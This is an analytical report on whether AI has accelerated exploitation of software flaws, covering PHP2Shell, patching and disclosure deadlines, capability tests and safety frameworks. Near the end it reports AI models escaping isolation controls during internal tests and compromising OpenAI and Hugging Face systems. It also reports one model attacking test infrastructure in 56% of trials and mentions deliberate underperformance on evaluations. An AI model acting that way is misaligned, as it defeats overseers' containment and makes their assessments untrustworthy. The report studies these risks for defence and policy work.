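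*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. CrowdSec saw 1,187 addresses send suspicious requests over five days, half of which sent only one. Known ways of exploiting the flaws need several requests to the same server, so most of these senders were probably testing or searching for targets.

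CrowdSec's data also suggest an explanation for the speed that does not involve AI. On 22 October, 405 addresses joined the attack within five hours, and 72% of them had attacked an earlier flaw, React2Shell, in the previous 90 days. CrowdSec concluded that one existing fleet of machines had switched targets in a morning. An attacker with such a fleet can start sending requests almost as soon as somebody publishes exploit code, whether or not the code works.

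Successful attacks came later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successes against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October. Three days later, Greig (2026) wrote in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that GreyNoise had seen at least six successes and that the security firm Dream had reported breaches of servers affiliated with the US government. Dream attributed the breaches to a Chinese group that had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw.

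*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the group's exploit as AI-assisted and says that the attackers took full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a breach of a European government body and signs that the attackers used AI agents. If both accounts are right, attackers with AI exploited PHP2Shell against real victims within about eight days of disclosure, an upper limit based on when the reports appeared.

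It is harder to say what these groups would have done without AI. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years, so people did not need AI to notice it. Turning it into a reliable attack is a different task, and Pearlman argues that because of AI, defenders can no longer dismiss a flaw as too hard to exploit. The PHP case fits that argument, but a well-funded state group might have managed the same attack with its own experts in a few more weeks.

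Six weeks after the patches, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. The lack of mass exploitation in October doesn't settle this, because the alarm may have prevented attacks. For instance, Constantin reports that Japanese banks went offline. But patching can't explain much of the early calm. On 22 October, by the count Greig cites, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services still ran affected versions and only about one million ran a fixed one. A better explanation is that a reliable exploit was hard to write, though that might not have remained true.

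### What AI companies can see

AI companies can read what attackers ask their models to do, so they have the strongest evidence of AI use. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts and found that 560 had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

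None of these figures measures speed. An attacker who wrote a malicious program in an hour would count the same as one who took a week. The rise in risk scores suggests that AI was helping with more demanding work, but Anthropic did not report how long the work took or how soon attackers exploited flaws after disclosure. It also studied only accounts for which it had enough detail, so heavy users and careless ones may be overrepresented.

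A later collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), presents selected operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the cyberattacks among them as cheaper but not new. Apart from one case of people copying a model's abilities, none of the operations involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, so they are a poor guide to what attackers would do with the strongest models.

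### Intervals without AI, and AI without intervals

| Case | Interval | Did attackers use AI? | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| marimo, April | 9 hours 41 minutes, measured | Not established | Probably similar |
| Criminal zero-day, May | None, because Google stopped the attack | Very likely | Possibly later, or not at all |
| Requests after the OCaml patch, August | About ten minutes, measured, but perhaps a coincidence | Inferred from the speed | A simple script could have sent them |
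| First PHP attempts, October | Hours or days before disclosure, measured | Not established | Probably similar |
| PHP breaches, October | About eight days at most, inferred | Reported by investigators | Probably possible, but slower |
| Patch-analysis framework, November | Not established | The tool itself is AI | The same work by hand |

Most of the precise intervals come from cases where nobody has shown that attackers used AI, while the best evidence of AI use mostly doesn't include an interval. This is partly because different organisations hold the evidence. Security firms record when an attack reaches a server but rarely see how the attacker prepared it. An AI company might see somebody use its model to analyse a new flaw but not see the attack they later launch from another network.

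According to The Next Web's account of Google's May report, a North Korean group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. This is direct evidence of large-scale AI use. To find out whether AI made the group faster, an investigator would have to match the prompts to later attacks and compare those with the group's attacks from before it used AI.

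### Why published cases are a skewed sample

Journalists and security firms naturally write about the fastest attacks, and the fastest attack gets faster as the number of attacks grows. Suppose attackers' waiting times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 days. Among n vulnerabilities, the shortest wait will average

100 / n days

The record is about one day with 100 vulnerabilities and about two and a half hours with 1,000, even though the attackers are no faster. A run of new speed records is therefore weak evidence that attackers are getting faster in a year when the number of exploited vulnerabilities is also rising.

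Commercial interests also affect which cases firms publish. In its report on PHP2Shell, CrowdSec points out that its protection was available 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's fix. Google's account of the criminal zero-day also advertises its defensive AI. These facts may be accurate, but a firm has less reason to publish a case in which its product made no difference. Early reports can also be wrong. Greig notes that Sophos, another security firm, announced a successful PHP attack and then retracted the claim, saying it had seen only a small number of failed attempts.

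Some uses of AI are under-reported because they leave little evidence. Google recognised AI in the May exploit partly because the criminals left an invented severity score in the code. Attackers who delete such traces, or rewrite the code themselves, may leave nothing to find. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of their prompts either. Attackers could also save time by using AI to choose targets or summarise advisories, which would leave no trace in the attack itself.

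These biases can make AI's share of attacks look higher or lower than it is. Suppose attackers carry out 100 fast attacks and use AI in 40 of them, so the true share is 40%. If investigators recognise the AI in ten of those 40, and journalists cover all ten but only one in ten of the other 90 attacks, readers see 19 stories, and 53% of them mention AI. If investigators recognise the AI in only two of the 40, and journalists cover attacks at the same rates, readers see about 12 stories, and 17% of them mention AI.

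### What one case can establish

A single well-documented case, if sound, can prove that something is possible and refute a claim that it never happens. Madhavapeddy's test shows that an expert with a publicly available model can find a real flaw from a vague description. The successes on GreyNoise's decoys show that a PHP2Shell exploit could work outside its inventors' lab.

A case report can also reveal a cause that a yearly average would hide. CrowdSec saw that hundreds of the addresses attacking PHP had previously targeted React2Shell, so it could distinguish existing attack machines being used on a new target from an influx of new attackers. A catalogue would record PHP2Shell only as two CVE numbers with a short interval before exploitation.

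A case report can't show how common fast exploitation is, because that requires knowing about the attempts that failed and the flaws that nobody attacked. By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell and two successes, both from one address. These counts don't measure the risk to a typical server, because many of the attempts used code that could not have worked, and a capable attacker would not need 100,000 tries.

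## How a gain in speed becomes a change in kind

An attacker who does familiar work faster can get a new result if they now meet a deadline they used to miss. The most obvious deadline is the day a company installs a patch for the flaw.

### Racing the patch

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this race with a short formula:

exposure = max(0, T − δ/m)

T is the time a defender takes to fix a vulnerability, δ is the time attackers would need to develop a reliable exploit without AI, and m is how many times faster AI makes them. If the fix comes before the exploit, the exposure is zero.

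Suppose T is 43 days, the median patching time in Verizon's 2026 report, and that T and the exploit time are both measured from the day of disclosure. Halving the exploit time from 40 days to 20 raises exposure from 3 days to 23, an almost eightfold increase. Cutting it from two days to one hour, a 48-fold speedup, raises exposure only from 41 days to about 43, an increase of about 5%.

Speed therefore matters most around the point where attackers overtake patching. Cutting the time to exploit a flaw from 100 days to 50 changes nothing, because companies still patch first. Once attackers are ahead, getting faster can't add more days of exposure than they currently need to exploit a flaw. If they already needed only about five days in 2023, as Mandiant's average suggests, faster exploitation can have added at most about five days of exposure for a typical company since then. That limit applies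 only to flaws attackers could already exploit, and AI may also make others exploitable.

Even when attackers can exploit a flaw before a company patches it, each day cut from patching time removes a full day of exposure. A company that patches in three days instead of 43 is exposed for 40 fewer days, whether attackers need two days or an hour.

### Every organisation has its own crossing point

A median doesn't show how much patching times vary. Suppose ten organisations patch after 2, 5, 10, 20, 35, 51, 70, 90, 120 and 200 days. Their median is also 43 days, but the formula gives quite different results for each organisation.

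| Exploit time | Exposure if everyone patches after 43 days | Average exposure of the ten | Organisations exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 3 days | 33 days | 5 |
| 20 days | 23 days | 45 days | 6 |
| 2 days | 41 days | 58 days | 9 |
| 1 hour | About 43 days | 60 days | 10 |

The sharp jump between the first two rows becomes a moderate rise, because slow organisations were already exposed. The last row matters most to an organisation that patches within two days, which was safe from a two-day exploit but is not safe from a one-hour one. The best defenders may therefore lose the most from the latest gains in speed.

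Real patching times are at least this uneven. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Each vulnerable machine counts as a separate instance, tracked from the day CISA lists the flaw. In 2025, 35% of instances were still unpatched after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024, and organisations had no near-term prospect of fixing 9% of them.

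The median time to fix one instance was nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer because it counts an organisation as finished only when it has patched its last affected machine. Nine days is the better guide to how many machines an attack could reach. But an attacker who needs only one way in might still find it until the last machine is patched, so 43 days is the better guide to how long that attacker has.

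The median of 43 days probably understates how long organisations take to fix flaws. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws from CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before. A median that included the unfinished cases would almost certainly be longer than 43 days, so the figure presumably covers only flaws that organisations finished fixing.

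Zero-days don't fit the formula well either. Attackers have a working exploit before disclosure, so the exploit time should be negative, but dividing δ by a larger m can only bring it close to zero. The formula therefore leaves out the days of exposure before disclosure.

Finally, exposure is only the time during which an attack could succeed. A company that blocks the attack at its firewall, or catches the intruder within an hour, may suffer little harm during 43 days of exposure, while one with no monitoring could suffer severe harm on the first day.

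### Cheap attempts and simultaneous ones

Lower costs can lead attackers to target victims they used to ignore. Suppose a small business would pay a criminal $500, and an attack on it has a 10% chance of success. Each attempt is then worth $50 on average. A criminal who must spend $400 on skilled labour per attempt will leave the business alone, but one who can use an AI agent for $5 per attempt will attack it and thousands like it.

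But cheap exploits put small targets at risk only if the rest of the crime is cheap too. If collecting the $500 takes $480 worth of a person's time, each success is worth $20 and each attempt is worth only $2 on average, so even a $5 attempt loses money.

*Certifying Ghosts* uses home robots as an example of what cheap attacks can reach. In March 2026, an open-source AI agent compromised three consumer robots and found flaws that affected whole fleets. The paper also points out that agents don't have to be very accurate. If an agent finds one real flaw in five attempts and runs continuously, it can still produce more findings than people can handle. The paper comes from Alias Robotics, which develops such agents. The demonstration also doesn't show that criminals would profit from attacking robots.

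Running many attacks at once can also change the outcome without making any single attack faster. Suppose defenders need a day to recognise a new attack and warn everyone else. In that day, one team could break into five companies, and 100 agents that each work as fast as the team could break into 500. The time to exploit is the same in both cases, so a catalogue would show no change.

Criminals have run simple scans in parallel for years, as with the fleet that switched to PHP in a morning. AI could let them also run work that needs judgement in parallel, such as adapting an exploit to each victim's network.

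Speed also makes projects worthwhile that would once have finished too late. If a vendor rewrites the faulty part of a program every 60 days, an exploit that takes 70 days to develop is useless by the time it is ready, but one that takes 20 days can be used for 40. Reading every code change in thousands of open-source projects was also impractical for a person but might be routine for a group of agents.

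*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. If both "several" and "a few" mean three, that is a 52-fold increase. A researcher who finds a few flaws a year can discuss each one with the vendor. Silvanovich writes that at the new rate, the parts of Project Zero's policy that depend on negotiating with vendors are becoming unmanageable.

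### Limits on attackers

Attackers may lack the capacity to use all the exploits that AI makes available, which is how Mosk explains why attacks on the Glasswing firms have not detectably risen.

Exposure can be converted into risk by adding a rate of attack. If attackers strike an exposed flaw r times a day on average, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − e^(−r × exposure)

With one attack every 100 days, 23 days of exposure gives a 21% chance of attack and 43 days gives 35%. Suppose AI makes ten times as many flaws exploitable but the number of attacks stays the same. Each flaw then attracts a tenth as many attacks, so 43 days of exposure gives only a 4% chance. A company with ten such flaws still faces a 35% chance overall, so the lower rate per flaw does not make the company safer.

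The other stages of an attack also limit the gain from faster exploit development. Suppose a ransomware campaign takes ten days, four to develop the exploit and six to choose victims, move through their networks and negotiate payment. Making the exploit ten times faster cuts the campaign to 6.4 days, so a group can run about 56% more campaigns. This limit would weaken if AI sped up the other stages too. In the state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic reported, AI carried out most of the work, so the number of people in a group does not necessarily limit how many attacks it can run.

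AI can also make attackers' secret exploits less valuable. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) of the security firm Margin Research describes a market in which government and other customers pay for flaws unknown to the manufacturer. If AI models are constantly examining the same software, somebody else may find and report the flaw soon after the sale. Because such an exploit is already on its way to becoming public, d'Antoine calls it a "half-day".

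This could reduce attackers' stockpiles, but it also gives them a reason to use each exploit sooner. A spy agency that expected an exploit to last two years might save it for an important target. If it expects two months, it may attack several less important targets immediately. The measured interval would then fall because exploits expire faster, even if writing them took as long as before. d'Antoine's argument is about incentives and includes no data on how buyers have behaved.

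### Whether defenders can keep up

Under Faghani's formula, defenders benefit if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally. If patching takes 43 days and exploitation takes 20, exposure lasts 23 days. If both sides become twice as fast, the times fall to 21.5 and 10 days, and exposure falls to 11.5 days.

Equal speedups are unlikely, because much of the time before a patch is installed goes on testing, approval and waiting until the system can be restarted. If only ten of the 43 days are technical work and AI halves those, patching still takes 38 days. Hurrying can also break software. The developers of rsync, a file-copying program, released fixes for six vulnerabilities in May, then another version in June to repair features that had stopped working properly (Openwall, 2026).

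AI can also lengthen patching times by finding flaws faster than a team can fix them. Faghani models a repair team as a queue. If a team can fix 100 flaws a month and 80 arrive, it keeps up. If AI raises discoveries by half, 120 arrive, and the backlog grows by 20 a month. After a year, 240 flaws are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two months if flaws are fixed in order of arrival. The team starts to fall behind once discoveries rise by more than 25%, so a modest speedup can have a large effect here too.

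Overload also makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Faghani assumes that the quality of these decisions stays at 1 while the work is within capacity, then declines:

quality = 1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1))

Here load is the incoming work divided by the team's capacity, and γ is how badly overload affects the team. If γ is 1 and the incoming work is twice capacity, quality falls to one half, which doubles the model's measure of risk even before a backlog builds up.

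In Qualys's data, the median time to fix an instance of a vulnerability stayed at nine days, and organisations fixed more instances than ever, but the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that organisations need automated repairs. Qualys sells a product for automating repairs. Some of the growth may also reflect more machines in its data.

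Faghani's simulation of 260 connected systems gives some support to the case for automation. It tested discovery at up to ten times the normal speed. At eight times the normal speed, in a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60%, to stop intruders from spreading, gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. Doubling repair capacity reduced risk more than weakening connections did, although Faghani writes in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repairs in networks of this kind.

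None of these numbers comes from a real company. Faghani presents the simulation as a check on how the model behaves, and leaves to future work the possibility that attackers and defenders adapt to each other. The model's repair team also has a fixed capacity, whereas a real company might hire more staff, buy better tools or stop using the software.

### Secrets that several people know

A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately and keeps the details secret until a patch is ready or a deadline passes. This period of secrecy is called an embargo. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes 90 days as the normal deadline, though the CERT/CC coordination centre allows 45 and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, allows 120. The deadline is a compromise between the vendor's need for time and users' right to know about a risk.

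An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Himanshu Anand, the researcher featured in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, argues that the 90-day period assumes the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. The next table gives the chance that somebody else finds a flaw during the embargo, if discoveries happen at random.

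| Average wait until someone else finds it | 90-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 7-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 9% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 100 days | 59% | 26% | 7% |
| 10 days | Over 99% | 95% | 50% |

Shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 helps most in the middle row. With either embargo, the secret is fairly safe in the first row and almost certain to leak in the last.

Linux developers think they are close to the last row. *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, tells people to treat any flaw they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to report the same one, often on the same day. Reporters must still leave the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the flaw) out of the public report and give it to the maintainers only on request.

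In the May 2026 discussion of this rule, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, agreed and pointed to the many duplicate reports. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that few people have found a given flaw even if anyone could, and that announcing it draws everyone's attention to it. He asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs. Faghani's model suggests that the rule could be temporary only if developers stopped adding new bugs, but Linux changes constantly.

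Duplicate reports are good evidence that honest researchers find the same flaws, but weaker evidence that criminals do, since criminals may use other models, examine other software or not be looking at all. A maintainer can't find out which of these is true in time to act on it. Bachmeyer (2026) makes this point in a message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion among open-source developers. Bachmeyer argues that one criminal with a similar model is enough to find the same flaw, so maintainers should refuse to keep flaws found with AI secret if secrecy slows down the fix.

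Another participant, whom Bachmeyer quotes, called publishing such flaws absurd, because private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. Stanley (2026), who began the discussion and coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was more torn. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* describes Stanley's temptation to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws, partly because there were so many. Stanley later wrote that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams".

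As a compromise, some maintainers have published the fix but left out anything that shows it concerns security. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a complaint that this also hides important fixes from the people who distribute the software. AI worsens this tradeoff because an attacker's agent can read every change and work out which ones matter, while a busy distributor without such a tool may miss the fix.

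### Shorter deadlines for vendors

Several organisations changed their disclosure rules in the second half of 2026:

| Organisation | Old deadline | New deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop | 90 days | 30 days | August 2026 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | 60 days, then 30 | February 2027, then January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 2027 |

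GNOME (2026) chose a shorter disclosure deadline mainly because maintainers usually fix a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all, so the rest of a longer deadline only delays publication. Attackers had little to do with the decision. Outside contributors sometimes fix a flaw once it is public and has a CVE number, so secrecy can prolong exposure even if no attacker knows about the flaw. GNOME thinks the shorter deadline would probably suit it better even without the increase in AI-generated reports, but considers immediate disclosure too extreme and unkind to maintainers.

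Project Zero's change depends more on attackers' speed. Its old policy kept a vulnerability's details secret for 30 days after a patch so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now learn those details from the patch almost immediately, and calls zero time from patch to exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) gives the dates of the two reductions.

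Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the company's new deadlines three days after Project Zero announced its own. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) attributes the change to the growing chance that others will find the same flaws. Google and Anthropic both develop models that find vulnerabilities, so they are asking vendors to respond faster to a problem that these models help create. Their reasoning can still be sound, but vendors and volunteers bear most of the burden.

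A short deadline can also expose users before a fix exists. PHP's maintainers took 58 days to release patches for the two flaws reported to them in August. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the details would have become public four weeks before the patches. The deadline might have made them work faster, but the fix required a lot of new code. In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes another developer who hopes other projects won't copy GNOME's deadline.

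Overloaded maintainers may be unable to respond to pressure at all. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that backlogs have forced vulnerability-reporting programmes to close, including one run by the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

So far, the best record of embargoes shows no clear collapse in their length. Openwall's figures cover 139 reports to a private list for Linux distributors between January and October 2026. The median embargo was 6.7 days. The monthly median fell to 2.1 days in September, but that month had only nine reports, and it was back at 5.0 days in October. These embargoes usually cover only the last stage before publication, so they provide little evidence about the 90-day deadline.

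Individual cases varied more. The embargo on one Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, was planned for five days but lasted four hours. The longest embargo lasted almost 58 days and covered a report that the eventual public announcement called "AI slop".

### Faster patching rules

Governments have begun to shorten the time organisations take to install patches. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to US federal agencies, citing as one reason that AI may narrow the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four criteria for judging a flaw's urgency: whether it is exposed to the internet, whether it is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives them.

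Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but may defer less dangerous ones, since a three-day deadline for everything would overwhelm most teams. In some cases, they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. Patching fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it, so this check becomes more important as exploits get faster.

The directive also affects private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Nobody yet knows how many agencies and providers will meet the deadlines. If they do, the formula implies a large benefit, because an agency that patches in three days is safe from any exploit that takes longer than that.

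In Europe, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026, with a first notice due within 24 hours. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that automated attacks will make this duty unworkable, because when agents probe every product all the time, exploitation is no longer a distinct event that someone can report. PHP2Shell drew millions of attempts within a day or so of the patch, which shows what such constant probing might look like. But the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, and almost all of those early attempts failed. Manufacturers that can tell successful attacks from failed ones would still have something useful to report.

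## Comparing the two signals and designing evaluations

A three-day patching deadline leaves defenders little time to react, so a warning is most useful if it comes before attackers get faster. Capability tests have given such warnings. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then planned as though each new model might reach "High", the second-highest level of cyber capability on its scale. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High.

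Exploit timing is a much slower signal than capability tests. For flaws published in the first half of 2026, analysts had to wait until 31 July to finish counting attacks that occurred within 31 days of publication. That was almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

But a test result can also come too late. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level. It released Astra 27 days later, while the median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to deal fully with a known exploited flaw. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, which made the short notice less dangerous.

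Tests also isolate the effect of AI better than timing data do, but they don't show whether criminals will use an ability. Timing data omit attacks that nobody notices or that begin with a stolen password.

Neither a benchmark score nor a time to exploit measures the harm a model does outside its assigned task. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal security tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them. With no criminal involved, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

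### Gaming and cheating

People can change the time to exploit without falsifying anything, because it depends on when the CVE record appears. If a government set a target for time to exploit, vendors could meet it by publishing records earlier, perhaps before a patch was ready, which would leave users worse off.

Developers have more control over capability tests, since they often choose the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. They also have conflicting incentives, because a high score helps them market the model, while a low one may let them avoid expensive safeguards.

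Models can distort the results too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A model might also do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, under the heading "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

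### When a measure reaches its limit

Once the median time to exploit reaches zero days, it can't show attackers getting faster at exploiting published flaws. Benchmarks have a similar limit, since they can't show further improvement once a model scores 100%. On ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws described earlier, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in the spring, and OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra had scored 100%.

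OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material, or information about it, during training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports that Astra succeeded nearly 40% of the time using about 75,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 12% of the time using nearly 140,000. If those token counts are averages per attempt, Astra needed roughly 190,000 tokens for each success and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 1.2 million.

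The gap between 100% and 40% does not measure how much contamination inflated the first score, because the new flaws may be harder and the two tests may have allowed different budgets. But the new test can still show improvement, while scores on the old one have already reached the maximum.

### Spring 2026 as a test case

The two signals diverged in April 2026. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models on several tests, and policymakers took the results seriously. Mosk notes that within a week of the model's announcement, the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest banks about it.

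The field data were mixed. Garrity found 10% more newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, but the number exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed. Google's monthly count rose sharply, while Mosk detected no change in attacks on the Glasswing firms.

One explanation is that attackers had already become faster but the evidence had not reached the catalogues, which would make exploit timing a late signal. Garrity marks the counts for recent flaws as incomplete for this reason. But Mosk's data run to late October and still show no clear increase, which is weak evidence against a delay of only a few months.

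Another is that restricted access was working. Criminals had no ordinary way to use Mythos Preview, and default filters limited what they could get from GPT-5.5, a public model of similar strength. Similar restrictions have continued. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but vetted security professionals can apply for three tiers of access with fewer blocks.

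OpenAI expects the advantage to be temporary, and its October policy paper calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. That window may be short. Mosk cites AISI's finding that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, perform about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, tested in July, was not as strong as Mythos Preview.

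Capability may also be a poor predictor of harm. Attackers already had much more public exploit code than they used, so a shortage of exploits may not have been what limited them. Garrity comes closest to this view. He considers frontier capabilities overhyped so far, but adds that the risk is not imaginary.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Later counts for flaws published in spring 2026 | After attackers can download an equally strong model |
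|---|---|---|
| Timing is a late signal | Grow more than earlier counts did over the same follow-up | Attacks rise, but the data show it late |
| Restricted access was working | Grow about as much as earlier counts did | Attacks rise |
| Capability predicts harm poorly | Grow about as much as earlier counts did | Attacks don't rise, even though attackers use the model |

The middle column requires dated copies of the catalogues. The last column requires evidence that attackers have adopted the model, because attacks would also stay flat if nobody used it.

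Defenders can download the same model, which complicates the last row. If successful attacks don't rise, attackers may have gained nothing, or defenders may have improved just as much. Counting attempted attacks would help distinguish these cases. If attempts rose but successful attacks didn't, better defence would be the likely reason.

AI companies' records could provide evidence sooner. If restrictions are holding attackers back, companies should see many blocked requests from accounts with no sign of legitimate security work, asking for help exploiting newly disclosed flaws. If they see few, attackers may not want AI help, or may be getting it elsewhere.

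The spring data were also too sparse to settle the question. Garrity counts about 200 attacked vulnerabilities per half-year. If these counts vary only by chance, comparing two half-years gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 30%. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only 12 weeks before the end of June, so the number of quickly exploited flaws among those published in those weeks would have had to rise by about 65% to raise the half-year count by 30%. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

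Restricted access is the simplest reason to expect no surge from Mythos Preview. But the flat counts don't show that the restrictions prevented attacks, since counts might have stayed flat anyway. A better test will be possible once attackers have an equally strong model. If one appeared in early November, the 30-day window for flaws published that month would close at the end of December, and reporting delays would push a useful result into 2027.

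### What safety frameworks measure

AI developers already have policies, called safety frameworks, that use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of this industry group has published a framework, and that all these frameworks treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum acknowledges that thresholds for those threats can be hard to set and evaluate.

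The next table summarises thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind also uses, and OpenAI's September assessment of Astra.

| Developer and subject | What a model must do to reach the threshold | What the threshold is based on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | New ability |
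| Google, cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm, whether from new abilities or from savings |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | New ability, with a cost limit |
| Anthropic, AI research (alternative) | Plausibly cause much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress | Speed |
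| Google, AI research | Replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | New ability, with a cost limit |
| Google, AI research (separate level) | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |

OpenAI's cyber threshold has no limit on time or cost, so a model that needed a year and $10 million to attack well-protected systems could meet it. Cutting the time to exploit published flaws from a week to an hour might not be enough to meet the threshold, even though it would expose many more companies.

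OpenAI judged Astra with public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. In the expert assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's framework, which also covers AI self-improvement, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so these requirements may change.

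A model that saves attackers a lot of time could meet Google's cyber threshold, because the threshold is based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. But "severe" harm is much harder to measure than a success rate. Google's early-warning evaluations test models on specific attack scenarios, with extra computing power and supporting software where appropriate. An "alert threshold" is meant to flag a model that might reach the danger level before its next full assessment. Google also considers outside evaluations and reports of incidents after release.

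Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model at its cyber threshold, partly because automated defences and changes in behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model. How much they limit it depends on how fast defenders adapt, which isn't part of the threshold.

The table of capabilities in Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but it has no cyber threshold. The company controls cyber misuse in other ways, such as the blocks and access tiers in its verification programme.

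Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most explicit speed threshold. Its rule on the rate of progress requires as much progress in one year as the previous rate would produce in two. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a ninefold improvement each year. Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold improvement, so a model would have to help achieve about that much in one year. Anthropic compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

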